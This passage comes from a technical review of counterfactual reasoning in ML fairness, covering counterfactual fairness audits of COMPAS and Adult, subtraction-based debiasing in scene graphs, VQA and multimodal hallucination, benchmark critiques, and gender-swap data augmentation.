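Whether they would have reached it depends on r, the correlation across people between the score they would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. If a person's standardized score is 1.5 in the actual world, their standardized score in the other world has mean 1.5r and variance 1 − r².

| r | Expected score in group 1 | Standard deviation | Chance of acceptance |
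|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |

The school accepted this applicant, so counterfactual fairness requires a chance of 1. The acceptance rule meets the requirement if r = 1 and violates it at the other two values, although the data are identical in all three cases. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups would not reveal r.

A correlation of 1 means that everyone would keep the same rank in either group. The correlation would be 0.5 if half the variance came from lasting ability and half from luck on the day, which would have turned out differently in the other world. Rosenblatt and Witter in effect assume a correlation of 1 in their proof, since they keep the standardized score at 1.5 when the group changes. Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions of the third rung, which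 is correct in theory.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the equivalence as settled, citing the two proofs. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) is more careful. It assumes that an analyst can recover one characteristic of a person, V, from the records, and that everything else is noise, such as the effect of a distracting neighbour on a student's homework. The imagined world keeps V and redraws the noise. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness reduces to parity among people with the same V, so existing methods for parity can enforce it. The assumptions about what to keep and what to redraw still belong to the third rung.

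Rosenblatt and Witter's experiment should be considered separately from the theory, because a simple method might still work better in practice. They compared the three levels with two benchmarks that adjust an ordinary model's predictions. One standardizes the predictions within each group and rescales them to the whole population, and the other gives each person the prediction at the same rank in the whole population. A low p-value in the table is evidence that predictions differ between groups.

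| Method | Root-mean-square error | p-value for parity |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.881 | below 0.001 |
| "Level 1" | 0.933 | below 0.001 |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | below 0.001 |
| Standardizing within groups | 0.919 | 0.983 |
| Matching ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Only the comparison with Level 2 supports Rosenblatt and Witter's conclusion that the benchmarks outperform all three existing algorithms. Their "Level 1" simply leaves out race and sex, which makes it the unaware predictor that Kusner and colleagues regard as unfair. Level 3 has a lower error than either benchmark but fails the parity test because the residuals of the exam scores are distributed differently in different groups. The Level 3 model assumes that these residuals are independent of race and sex, so the model is wrong. As Silva points out, a predictor built on a wrong causal model can't be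 used to judge the definition of counterfactual fairness.

Level 2 passes the parity test, but both benchmarks are more accurate than it is. An organisation that wants parity should prefer the benchmarks, which need no causal model. However, the experiment cannot show that the benchmarks treat each person as that person would have been treated in another group, because that depends on r.

Rosenblatt and Witter also examined how the methods ranked 40 randomly chosen Black men. The benchmarks kept the order given by the full regression, while the three levels produced very different orders. Rosenblatt and Witter argue that a fair method should preserve the order within a group because people will find such a method easier to trust. Silva replies that methods using different information will naturally disagree when the data are noisy. In Silva's version of the test, the regression's order was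 also a poor match for the students' true first-year grades, so there is little merit in preserving it.

### Audits that admit uncertainty about the model

If the data do not determine the value of a fairness measure, an auditor can report a range. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) apply this approach to COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. They run an algorithm that proposes causal graphs from the data, and discard any graphs that contradict background knowledge. They then sample many causal models that fit both a remaining graph and the data, compute the measure in each model, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results. This range may be narrower than the sharp bounds. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, its width also depends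 on the prior weights the sampler gives them.

The resulting graph contains no causal path from race to the COMPAS score, so the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet the share of defendants with a high score was 25 percentage points larger among African-Americans than among others. The method attributes the whole difference, with a range of 23 to 28 points, to hidden common causes, and Rho and colleagues give a defendant's zip code as a possible example. They argue that an auditor should still treat the disparity as unfair, even though the score is counterfactually fair.

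For sex, the ranges are much wider. A woman with at most two prior charges and a current misdemeanour charge would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score had she been a man. A woman with more than two prior charges and a current felony charge would have been 2 to 41 points less likely. For the other two combinations of prior and current charges, the range includes zero. An average over all women could hide this reversal.

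The graph may also be wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* resamples the data many times, runs a graph-finding algorithm on each sample and collects all the graphs that fit. For each graph, it fits linear equations, computes every person's record under the other value of the protected attribute and counts how many decisions change. On synthetic data and with no background knowledge, a logistic regression reversed an average of 21% of its negative decisions (range 0 to 60%) when the attribute changed from 0 to 1. When the analysts specified that the attribute came before the other two variables, the average rose to 58% (range 50 to 67%). When they instead ruled out an effect of the attribute on one of those variables, the average was 0.4%.

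The paper also trained three classifiers on the records of 6,150 defendants in the COMPAS data, leaving out race. Under the assumption that race, age and sex come before criminal history, changing white defendants' race to African-American turned between 27 and 42% of their low-risk predictions into high-risk ones, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the figure was 28.8% across graphs, to one decimal place. This range accounts only for uncertainty about the graph. The method assumes that there are no hidden variables and carries each person's residuals over unchanged, which fixes the coupling in the same way as setting r = 1.

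The two studies reach opposite conclusions about race with data from the same source. They audit different systems (Rho and colleagues examine the COMPAS score itself), and they also make different assumptions about hidden common causes. If race comes first, any association between race and prior convictions has to be an effect of race when hidden common causes are impossible, but not necessarily when they are possible.

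Deciding which variables are confounders and which are mediators can also reverse a verdict. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present a tool called FairMind that estimates causal effects and has a language model write up the results. They apply it twice to a census data set called Adult, to find out why women are more likely than men to have a low income:

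| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Household relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Difference between women and men | 19 points | 17 points |
| Finding | Direct effect of sex of 16 points | Total effect of sex of 0.5 points |

The first analysis points to discrimination, and the second finds almost none. The second treats a person's household relationship as associated with sex through shared causes instead of as an effect of sex, and this variable accounts for nearly all of the difference. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* treats relationship as an effect of sex in the same data set and finds with high confidence that its classifiers are unfair to women. This treatment is more plausible, because the category "husband" or "wife" depends on a person's sex. If an audit gives only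 the final number, readers can't tell that somebody made this choice.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All of these methods represent race or sex as a variable that the analyst can set while leaving the other equations alone. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that this misrepresents what sex is. On their view, social relations and meanings make up the category, so it is not a separate trait with social effects. Suppose that being a woman in some society partly means being expected to look after children. An arrow from sex to part-time work then presents part of the category as one of its effects, and nobody can change sex while leaving the mechanism that links it to part-time work intact.

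The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts Kohler-Hausmann's objection that counterfactuals reduce race to its outward signs, such as skin colour. According to a related argument reported in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), race and gender shape so much of a person's life that it makes no sense to imagine two people who differ only in race or gender.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) also argue, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, that to judge whether Nora would have got a loan if she had not been Latina, we have to decide which imagined version of Nora is relevantly similar to the real one. Different standards of similarity can give contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that social categories usually cannot be manipulated in this way, and that anyone who uses such counterfactuals should state the value judgments behind them.

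Part of this criticism rests on a misdescription of counterfactual fairness. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe it as keeping a person's other features the same, but Kusner and colleagues let everything downstream of the attribute change. It is still hard to say what changing the attribute itself consists of.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, experimenters who randomize the names on job applications intervene on how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues add that we can call unfairness real only because plausible causal chains lead from race to the outcome.

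Silva is blunter and calls the objection a "zombie". Its premises are that race has many aspects and that no single intervention obviously controls them all. Even if both are true, some aspect of race could still be a cause. Silva also quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who noted that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service. That organisation has an interest in denying that race affects scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. This may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't count against their argument.

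*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which leave all the equations in place and trace a difference in the attribute back to different background factors. The analyst therefore doesn't have to assume that sex can change while every other mechanism stays the same, but must assume how closely the background factors in the imagined world resemble the actual ones, which data can't determine either.

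The replies work for any aspect of race or sex that someone can change, such as the name on an application. They are weaker for the full definition of counterfactual fairness, which depends on how a person's life would have gone. The lender's applicant might have had a different job if she had lived as a man since birth, but her job would have been the same if the lender had only mistaken her for a man on the day she applied. "Had she been a man" could mean either, so the analyst has to specify which aspect of sex changes, and when, before the equation has a definite meaning.

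## Removing bias by subtracting a network's "counterfactual" output

A family of debiasing methods relies on the fact that a neural network, unlike an applicant's life, can be rerun with part of its input missing. These methods run the network once on the full input and once with some part blocked, treat the second output as the bias, and subtract it from the first. They began in computer vision in 2020 and now include methods for large multimodal models, which process images and text together. Most of the papers on these methods call the blocked run a counterfactual.

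### Relationships between objects in a photograph

A scene graph lists the objects in an image and the relationships between them, such as "dog standing on surfboard". The people who labelled Visual Genome, the standard data set, mostly chose general words such as "on" and "near", and networks trained on their labels do the same. In *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) wanted to remove this preference for vague words but keep the useful part of the bias, such as the fact that people read books more often than they eat them, which helps a network rule out silly answers.

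Their causal graph describes the network. The image determines the visual features X of a pair of objects, and these features determine the object classes Z, such as "dog" and "surfboard". The relationship Y depends on X, on Z and on the region of the image that contains both objects. Three branches of the network score every possible relationship, and a fusion formula combines the scores. The simpler of the paper's two formulas, SUM, adds them:

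y = W_x x' + W_v v' + z'

Here x' stands for the objects' features, v' for the region around them and z' for their classes, while W_x and W_v are learned weights. Training is conventional and leaves the bias in place. At test time, the method computes the score twice. The second run replaces x with x̄, the average feature in the training set, but keeps the classes z that the network derived from the real x. The final score is

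TDE = Y_x(u) − Y_{x̄,z}(u)

where u is the image. TDE stands for total direct effect, which is the effect of the objects' appearance that does not pass through their classes. In the lending example, it corresponds to the direct effect of 0.32, weighted by women's jobs.

Suppose the object branch gives "on" 3.0 points and "standing on" 2.0 for a dog on a surfboard, but 2.5 and 0.5 for average features. The two context branches together add 1.5 to "on" and 0.2 to "standing on".

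| Relationship | Full run | Blocked run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 3.0 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 2.5 + 1.5 = 4.0 | 0.5 |
| standing on | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 1.5 |

The ordinary network predicts "on", and the subtraction gives "standing on". The context scores are the same in both runs, so they cancel. Under SUM, the method therefore ranks relationships by the object branch's scores alone, minus a value for each relationship that is the same for every image.

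The paper's ablation shows how much the constant matters, though the paper does not point this out. Tang and colleagues measure mean recall, the share of labelled relationships that appear among the network's top predictions, averaged so that rare relationships count as much as common ones. For a network called MOTIFS, given the correct object classes, mean recall in the top 20 was 11.5% with the ordinary output, 13.0% with the object branch alone and 18.5% with TDE. If the code follows the formula, 5.5 of the 7 points gained come from subtracting a fixed penalty for each relationship. Context may still have some influence, because MOTIFS uses neighbouring objects to compute each object's features. Context does not cancel under the paper's other formula, GATE, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. TDE also reached 18.5% with GATE, up from 12.2%.

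The method did more than favour rare words. For combinations of objects and a relationship that never occurred in training, recall in the top 50 predictions rose from 10.9% to 14.4%, whereas giving rare relationships more weight during training reduced it to 0.7%. Ordinary recall fell, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to the labels, because the method often predicted a more specific relationship where the annotator had written only "on".

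### Questions about an image

In visual question answering, a network receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. It can often do well without the image. In an early data set, "yes" was correct for nearly 90% of the questions that began "Do you see a", and "tennis" for about 40% of sports questions. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) proposed CF-VQA in *Counterfactual VQA* to reduce this language bias. They distinguish the bias from useful language context. The words "what color" rightly narrow the answers to colours, but a network should not call green bananas yellow because most bananas are yellow.

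In the causal graph, the question, the image, and a mediator K that combines the two each have an arrow to the answer. Each arrow is a branch of the network that scores every possible answer, giving the scores z_q, z_v and z_k. One of the paper's two formulas for fusing these scores, also called SUM, is log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network is trained to answer correctly from the fused score and also from the question branch alone and the image branch alone, so the question branch learns which answers usually go with which questions.

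In the blocked run, the question score stays and a constant c replaces the other two. The method picks the answer with the highest value of

log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k) − log σ(z_q + 2c)

which Niu and colleagues call the total indirect effect. Suppose the question is what colour some bananas are, the bananas are green, and c is 0.

| Answer | z_q | z_v | z_k | Full run | Blocked run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
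| yellow | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| green | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.31 | −1.31 | 1.0 |

The plain network answers "yellow" because "yellow" has the higher score, −0.13. All of the support for "yellow" comes from the question, so blocking the image leaves its score unchanged and the difference is 0. "Green" depends on the image and has the higher score after the subtraction.

### The choice of blocked value

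The result depends on c. If both answers share one c, "green" wins as long as c is below about 1.26. Above that, the blocked scores of both answers approach zero, so little is subtracted and "yellow" wins again. If each answer can have its own c, the subtraction can produce any ranking. For example, setting c to −2 for "yellow" alone gives it a difference of 2.0, so it wins even though the image, the question and the three branches haven't changed.

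Niu and colleagues use one constant, c, for all answers. They argue that a person with no information would guess at random, and that a uniform value gives a safe estimate of the bias. During training, the method adjusts c so that the blocked output is about as sharply peaked as the full one. The paper also tries two alternatives on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose typical answers differ between training and test questions. The base network, S-MRL, answered 38.46% of the test questions correctly.

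| Blocked value | Accuracy with SUM | Accuracy with the other fusion formula |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant for every answer | 55.05% | 51.27% |
| Values that follow answer frequencies in training | 38.06% | 46.29% |
| A separate constant for each answer, learned without constraint | 27.52% | 31.27% |

With SUM, the method can add 17 percentage points or take away 11, depending on which value is used. The causal graph does not determine which value is right. Using the training frequencies is just as defensible in principle, since people who can't see an image but know how others usually answer would guess accordingly. Niu and colleagues support the uniform value with the results in this table, so their argument for it depends on how good the benchmark is.

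### What the subtraction computes

Tang and colleagues call their blocked run a counterfactual because it sets the object features to x̄ but keeps the object classes as if the real features were still there, which they call a "clash of worlds". An intervention would also set the features to x̄, but it would let the classes change in response. This distinction is correct in general. For a population of people, Y_{x̄,Z_x} would belong to the third rung, like the nested terms in the lending example.

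For these networks, however, the formulas imply that the distinction makes no difference, although neither of the 2020 papers derives this. Once an image has gone through the network, the classes Z_x have a known value z. Y_{x̄,Z_x}(u) is then the network's output for that image under the joint intervention do(X=x̄, Z=z), which an engineer can compute by setting the two internal values and running the remaining layers. Because the image is known and the weights are fixed, there are no background factors to infer and no coupling to choose. The second and third rungs therefore coincide, as they do in any fully deterministic system.

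In CF-VQA, K is defined to take the blocked value whenever either the image or the question is missing, so removing the image replaces both z_v and z_k with c. The subtracted term is therefore the output under do(image = blocked) with the question left in place. Niu and colleagues call the resulting difference a total indirect effect, but it is the total effect of giving this network the image when it already has the question.

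We can still say that the network would have produced certain scores without the image, provided that "without the image" means "with c in place of two scores". But this is not a counterfactual about the photograph or the people who labelled it. The average feature x̄ is not a picture of the same beach without the dog, and Tang and colleagues note that the wiped-out dog in their illustration is not part of the image processing. The blocked run also can't show whether an annotator who wrote "on" would have written "standing on" under clearer instructions. Niu and colleagues mention that people tend to ask visual questions about things they can see. If the bananas had not been in the photograph, probably nobody would have asked about their colour. Describing that world would require a model of how people choose, question and label photographs.

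Later papers use both "intervention" and "counterfactual" for much the same step. *Causal-Ex* (Tan, Rajanala and colleagues, 2025) looks for brief facial expressions in video and subtracts the network's output for blank frames. It writes the blank-frame run as do(V=V_0), calls it counterfactual, and cites Pearl's back-door criterion, a condition for adjusting for confounders that has no role in a subtraction. The gain was tiny, with the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, rising from 0.3852 to 0.3880 on one data set and from 0.3693 to 0.3701 on another. *Eliminating the Language Bias for Visual Question Answering with fine-grained Causal Intervention* (2024) subtracts the output of a question branch that receives partly masked questions, and describes this as an intervention on "counterfactual samples". *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026) blocks a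 model's attention to the image from a middle layer onwards and calls the result both a "mask-level intervention" and a counterfactual branch.

### A benchmark that rewards reversal

The rise from 38.46% to 55.05% on VQA-CP v2 made CF-VQA the most accurate method of its time among those that did not generate extra training examples. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to distrust such results. The benchmark's makers grouped questions by their first few words and their answer, then assigned whole groups to either training or testing, so the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. For example, if "yes" is the usual answer to some type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test.

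Teney and colleagues tried a method that ignores the image and reads only enough of the question to identify its type. It picks answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequency in training. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with Niu and colleagues' results for S-MRL.

| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
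| CF-VQA training, but only z_k at test time | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| CF-VQA with the subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |

More than half of CF-VQA's gain comes from training with the extra branches, before any subtraction. Most of the remaining gain is on yes/no questions, where random guessing also does very well. On the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, the whole method adds 2.4 points. With a different base network, UpDn, CF-VQA scored 44.97% on these questions. That is below the published 46.05% for UpDn alone, though above the 41.72% that Niu and colleagues got when they trained it themselves.

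Teney and colleagues did not test CF-VQA, but its formula favours the same reversal. When c is very low, log σ(z_q + 2c) is almost equal to z_q + 2c, so the method subtracts nearly the whole question score, and answers that were more common in training get a larger penalty. Niu and colleagues' supplementary results fit this explanation. Their best model got 90.61% of the yes/no questions right on the reversed test set, but only 66.24% on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set. There is no obvious reason why a network that merely ignored those frequencies would do so much better when they are reversed.

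Niu and colleagues argue that their method does not over-correct, because accuracy on a more balanced data set, VQA v2, fell only from 63.10% to 60.94%. However, they retrained the model on VQA v2 for this check, a practice that was common at the time and that Teney and colleagues criticize. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model trained on it has little imbalance to reverse, and the check does not reveal over-correction.

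One of their deliberately simple methods shows how large the damage can be. It pairs questions with random images during training and penalizes the network for giving the original answer a high score. With the penalty tuned for overall test accuracy, the network reached 55.37% on the VQA-CP test set, about the same as CF-VQA. But on held-out questions from the training set, its accuracy was only 54.24%, compared with 64.73% for the base network. They recommend setting aside 8,000 training questions, testing the same trained model on these and on the test set, and focusing on questions in the "other" category. They also warn against tuning methods on the test set, which many papers had done because the benchmark has no official validation set.

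### Multimodal models

Multimodal models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. A widely used remedy, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the real image v and on a noisy copy v*, and computes the score of each possible next word as

(1 + α) Z(v, q) − α Z(v*, q)

where q is the text so far and α sets the strength of the correction. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Robustness of Vision-Language Models via Self-Critical Inference Framework*, rewrite this as Z(v, q) + α[Z(v, q) − Z(v*, q)]. The bracket is CF-VQA's subtraction, with a noisy image in place of the constant. Visual contrastive decoding adds it to the ordinary score, whereas CF-VQA uses the difference alone.

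The paper's own method repeats the blocked run with several altered images and averages the results. It also rewords the question several times and takes the highest score for each word. The paper reports that more runs make the model more robust, both on standard data sets and on a new benchmark built separately for each model. Part of this benchmark consists of questions that the model gets wrong in the same way with the real image and with content-free images. The ordinary model's most probable answer to all of these is wrong by construction, so a method can't lose any correct answers there. The results on standard data sets are therefore better evidence.

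Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, dispute that contrastive decoding reduces hallucination at all. Much of the evidence in its favour comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of which have the answer "yes". The models they tested say "no" too often on most of its subsets. With a noisy image they say "no" even more often, so subtracting that output pushes the answers towards "yes". To show that this shift is enough to explain the gains, Yin and colleagues compared the method with two shams. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on two subsets of POPE:

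| Method | Random subset: accuracy | Random subset: "yes" answers | Adversarial subset: accuracy | Adversarial subset: "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 87.1% | 39.2% | 83.6% | 42.6% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 88.6% | 46.4% | 81.9% | 53.1% |
| Request to say "yes" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 83.7% | 44.0% |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.6% | 50.1% |

The second sham matches or beats contrastive decoding on both subsets. Other reported gains come from a rule, normally used with contrastive decoding, that excludes improbable words. When a model picks its words at random, this rule alone brings it closer to always choosing the most probable one. Yin and colleagues found that the rule accounted for most of the improvement in that setting.

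These results leave open whether the subtraction also carries some useful information about individual images. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on LLaVA-v1.5-7B's "yes" answers. A useful correction would push the wrong answers towards "no" and leave the correct ones alone. Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes", and the size of its correction distinguished wrong answers from correct ones barely better than chance. This is probably because the noisy image still contains much of the evidence about which objects are present, so the subtraction largely cancels that evidence. Adding the same number to the "yes" score for all 9,000 questions gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than the ordinary model (85.49%) and each of three contrastive methods. The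 researchers picked the number that worked best on those same questions, so this isn't a usable method, but it shows that the gains require no information about the image.

In captions, random noise of similar size did better than the visual contrastive correction. The model mentioned an absent object in 51.4% of captions with noise, 57.2% with the correction, and 50.0% when it chose the most probable word each time. The two critiques cover open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. Bendre and colleagues examined the internal layers of only one of these models. Both critiques are about whether the correction works, not whether it should be called "counterfactual".

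Researchers are still changing how they block the image. *Mask What Matters* (2026) lists earlier methods that retrieve other images from a database, add misleading instructions or alter the model's own caption. Other researchers adjust how much they subtract. In *Beyond Spurious Signals*, Wu, Huang and Wu (2025) study sarcasm detection, where a model may learn that posts with the word "weather" or a picture of a ceramic mug are usually sarcastic. One of their methods subtracts α times the output for the misleading part of the image and β times the output for the misleading part of the text, using the α and β that give the best score on validation data. They present the result as a natural direct effect, but a causal effect is a difference between two outcomes, with no weights to tune. Because α and β are tuned, the result is a calibrated prediction, and its merit depends on how well it works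 on new data.

### Averaging over backgrounds instead

Other computer vision methods are presented as estimating only an interventional quantity. They treat the background as a confounder, because it is associated with the object and also affects the classifier's output, and they apply the adjustment formula. For an object x, the formula averages the classifier's output over backgrounds z, weighting each background by its frequency, P(z). Suppose a classifier has to label a waterbird photographed on land. It gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 when this bird is in front of water and 0.4 when it is on land, so it mislabels the photograph. If half of all backgrounds are water, the adjusted probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65, and the label becomes correct. If only a tenth are water, the adjusted probability is 0.45 and the label stays wrong. The weights P(z) matter as much here as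 the blocked value does in a subtraction, but they are the frequencies of backgrounds in the world, so an engineer can measure them or state which population of backgrounds the classifier should handle.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, combine this adjustment with a subtraction. They work with CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as vectors and scores how well they match. The method has four steps:

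1. Estimate one vector for the object and one for the background, by weighting each patch of the image according to how well it matches the possible classes.
2. Subtract a multiple of the background's score from the score of the whole image. This is a total direct effect like the one for scene graphs.
3. Mix the object vector with vectors for other scenes, which come from a separate data set, from other images in the batch or from written descriptions. Score each mixture and average the results.
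4. Take a weighted average of the scores from steps 2 and 3.

On Waterbirds, a data set that places birds on typical and untypical backgrounds, the method raised accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background from 34.55% to 79.16%, using one version of CLIP and scenes from a separate data set. The objects around a person can also mislead CLIP about the person's gender. On a set of photographs balanced by gender, CLIP correctly identified the gender in 91.8% of pictures of men and 85.6% of pictures of women. Using written scene descriptions, the method reduced this gap from 6.2 to 0.8 percentage points, mostly by raising accuracy for women to 91.8%.

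These gains are larger and more useful than most of those from subtraction alone, and the goal of accuracy across backgrounds needs no coupling between worlds. The final score is still not P(Y | do(x)), because step 3 also subtracts a multiple of each new scene's own score and step 4 brings back the original image. The adjustment assumes that patches can be sorted cleanly into object and background, and that a mixture of two vectors behaves like a photograph of the object in the new scene. An engineer can test the second assumption by photographing the same object in several places and comparing the scores.

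## Swapping words and rewriting texts

Many methods for finding and removing bias in language systems pair a text with an edited version that differs in one attribute, such as the gender of the person it describes. The edit can be as simple as changing "he is late" to "she is late". A tester can run a model on both versions and compare the outputs. A developer can also add the edited versions to the training data, a technique called counterfactual data augmentation.

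Swapping words and rewriting texts both require someone to decide which attribute to change, what must stay the same, and whether the edit comes from a word list, a person or a language model. Edited text used for training also needs a label. The original label normally still applies when the edit changes a job applicant's gender, but it is reversed when the edit turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one.

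### Word lists

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, introduced the term. If an intervention c turns a text x with label y into c(x), the augmented data set is

D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}

The basic intervention swaps every word on a list of pairs such as he/she, actor/actress and king/queen. A grammatical version also replaces "her" with "him" or "his" as the grammar requires, and it leaves words alone if they refer to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth doesn't become King Elizabeth.

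Lu and colleagues tried this on coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. For "The doctor ran because he is late", they compared a network's score for linking "doctor" with "he" to its score for linking "doctor" with "she" in the swapped sentence. For one network, the absolute difference averaged 3.00 over dozens of occupations. After augmentation it was 1.03, and accuracy on ordinary texts rose from 67.2 to 67.4. In a language model, a similar measure fell from 0.054 to 0.029 with the grammatical version and to 0.008 with the basic one. The basic version uses the same swaps for training and testing, so they expected it to remove nearly all of the measured bias.

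Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that leaving gendered words unswapped when they refer to named people can strengthen stereotypes. If a text about Tom says "he is a successful and powerful executive", the augmented data contain this sentence twice with "he" and never with "she". To avoid this, they swap first names too, pairing 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that are about as common and as specific to their gender. They also replace each document, with probability one half, by its swapped version instead of adding copies, because in a duplicated corpus almost every word occurs an even number of times.

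Tests of the method used word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In news text, the association of gendered words with arts or mathematics had an effect size of 1.32. Plain swapping reduced it to 0.67, and swapping names as well brought it to −0.19. In a test of careers and family that uses first names as its gendered words, the effect size was 1.74 before swapping, 1.79 after plain swapping and 1.45 after swapping names as well. Plain swapping therefore didn't reduce bias for gendered words that weren't on the list. It also left indirect bias, such as a link between "football" and "business" that arises because both occur near masculine words. Swapping names as well made the clusters of formerly biased words 49% less pure on average, which only partly solves the problem.

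Word lists work worse in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, turning "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) into a phrase about a woman requires changing all three words. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence's grammar.
2. Change the gender of one noun.
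3. Infer which other words have to agree with it.
4. Put those words into their new forms.

Across four languages, this reduced stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5, from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. By contrast, a model trained on naive swaps assigned a higher log-probability to the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" (−27.1) than to the correct masculine phrase (−27.8).

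A swap can also produce a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause, changed to be about a man. Reading a random sample of the edited texts is an easy way to find such failures.

### What a swap measures

Suppose a résumé scorer ignores pronouns but gives a point for having captained a men's football team. An auditor takes men's résumés that include this line, changes every "he" to "she" and runs the scorer again. No score changes, so the gap is 0, which correctly measures the effect of the pronouns on the score when the rest of the résumé stays the same.

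How these men would have scored as women is a different question, because their résumés would have had different contents. Suppose half would have had an equivalent line worth the same point, such as the captaincy of a women's team, and half would have had none. Their average score for this item would have been 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 instead of 1, so the expected counterfactual gap is 0.5. For any one man, the gap is either 0 or 1. The one-half share is an assumption about how people's lives would have gone, and we can't get it from editing the résumés.

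The result of a swap also depends on which words are on the list. If the scorer gave the point only for men's teams, an auditor who changed only the pronouns would still find a gap of 0, while one who also changed "men's" to "women's" would find a gap of 1.

A swap is enough when the question is whether the network is sensitive to particular words. For instance, an employer may want to know that the score doesn't depend on an applicant's pronouns or first name.

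Augmentation has the same limit as the pronoun test. Each swapped résumé keeps its original label, so if the recruiters who produced the labels favoured men, swapping removes the association between pronouns and success but not the one between football captaincies and success. A scorer trained on the augmented data can still favour men by giving higher scores for captaincies, and the pronoun test will not detect it.

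### Identity terms in online comments

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the swap into a fairness criterion for classifiers that flag toxic comments. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Counterfactual token fairness requires that

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε

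for every comment x and every version x' with one identity term in place of another. They stress that they change only words in the text and not anybody's identity. This avoids the dispute over whether race or sex can be a cause, but it also makes the criterion much narrower than the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues.

They compared three remedies. Blindness replaces all identity terms with one special token. Augmentation adds swapped comments with the original label. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training objective,

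λ |g(x) − g(x')|

where g is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability and λ sets the strength. They trained the classifiers on Wikipedia comments with 35 identity terms and held back 12 others. The table shows the average gap between the predictions for a non-toxic comment and its swapped versions.

| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.140 | 0.091 |
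| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing removed nearly all of the gap for the terms used in training but only about a sixth for new terms, and blindness barely reduced it for new terms. An audit using the training list would have missed this. Predictions can also be equal but wrong, as when blindness gave both example sentences a 61% probability of being toxic, while logit pairing gave both 14%.

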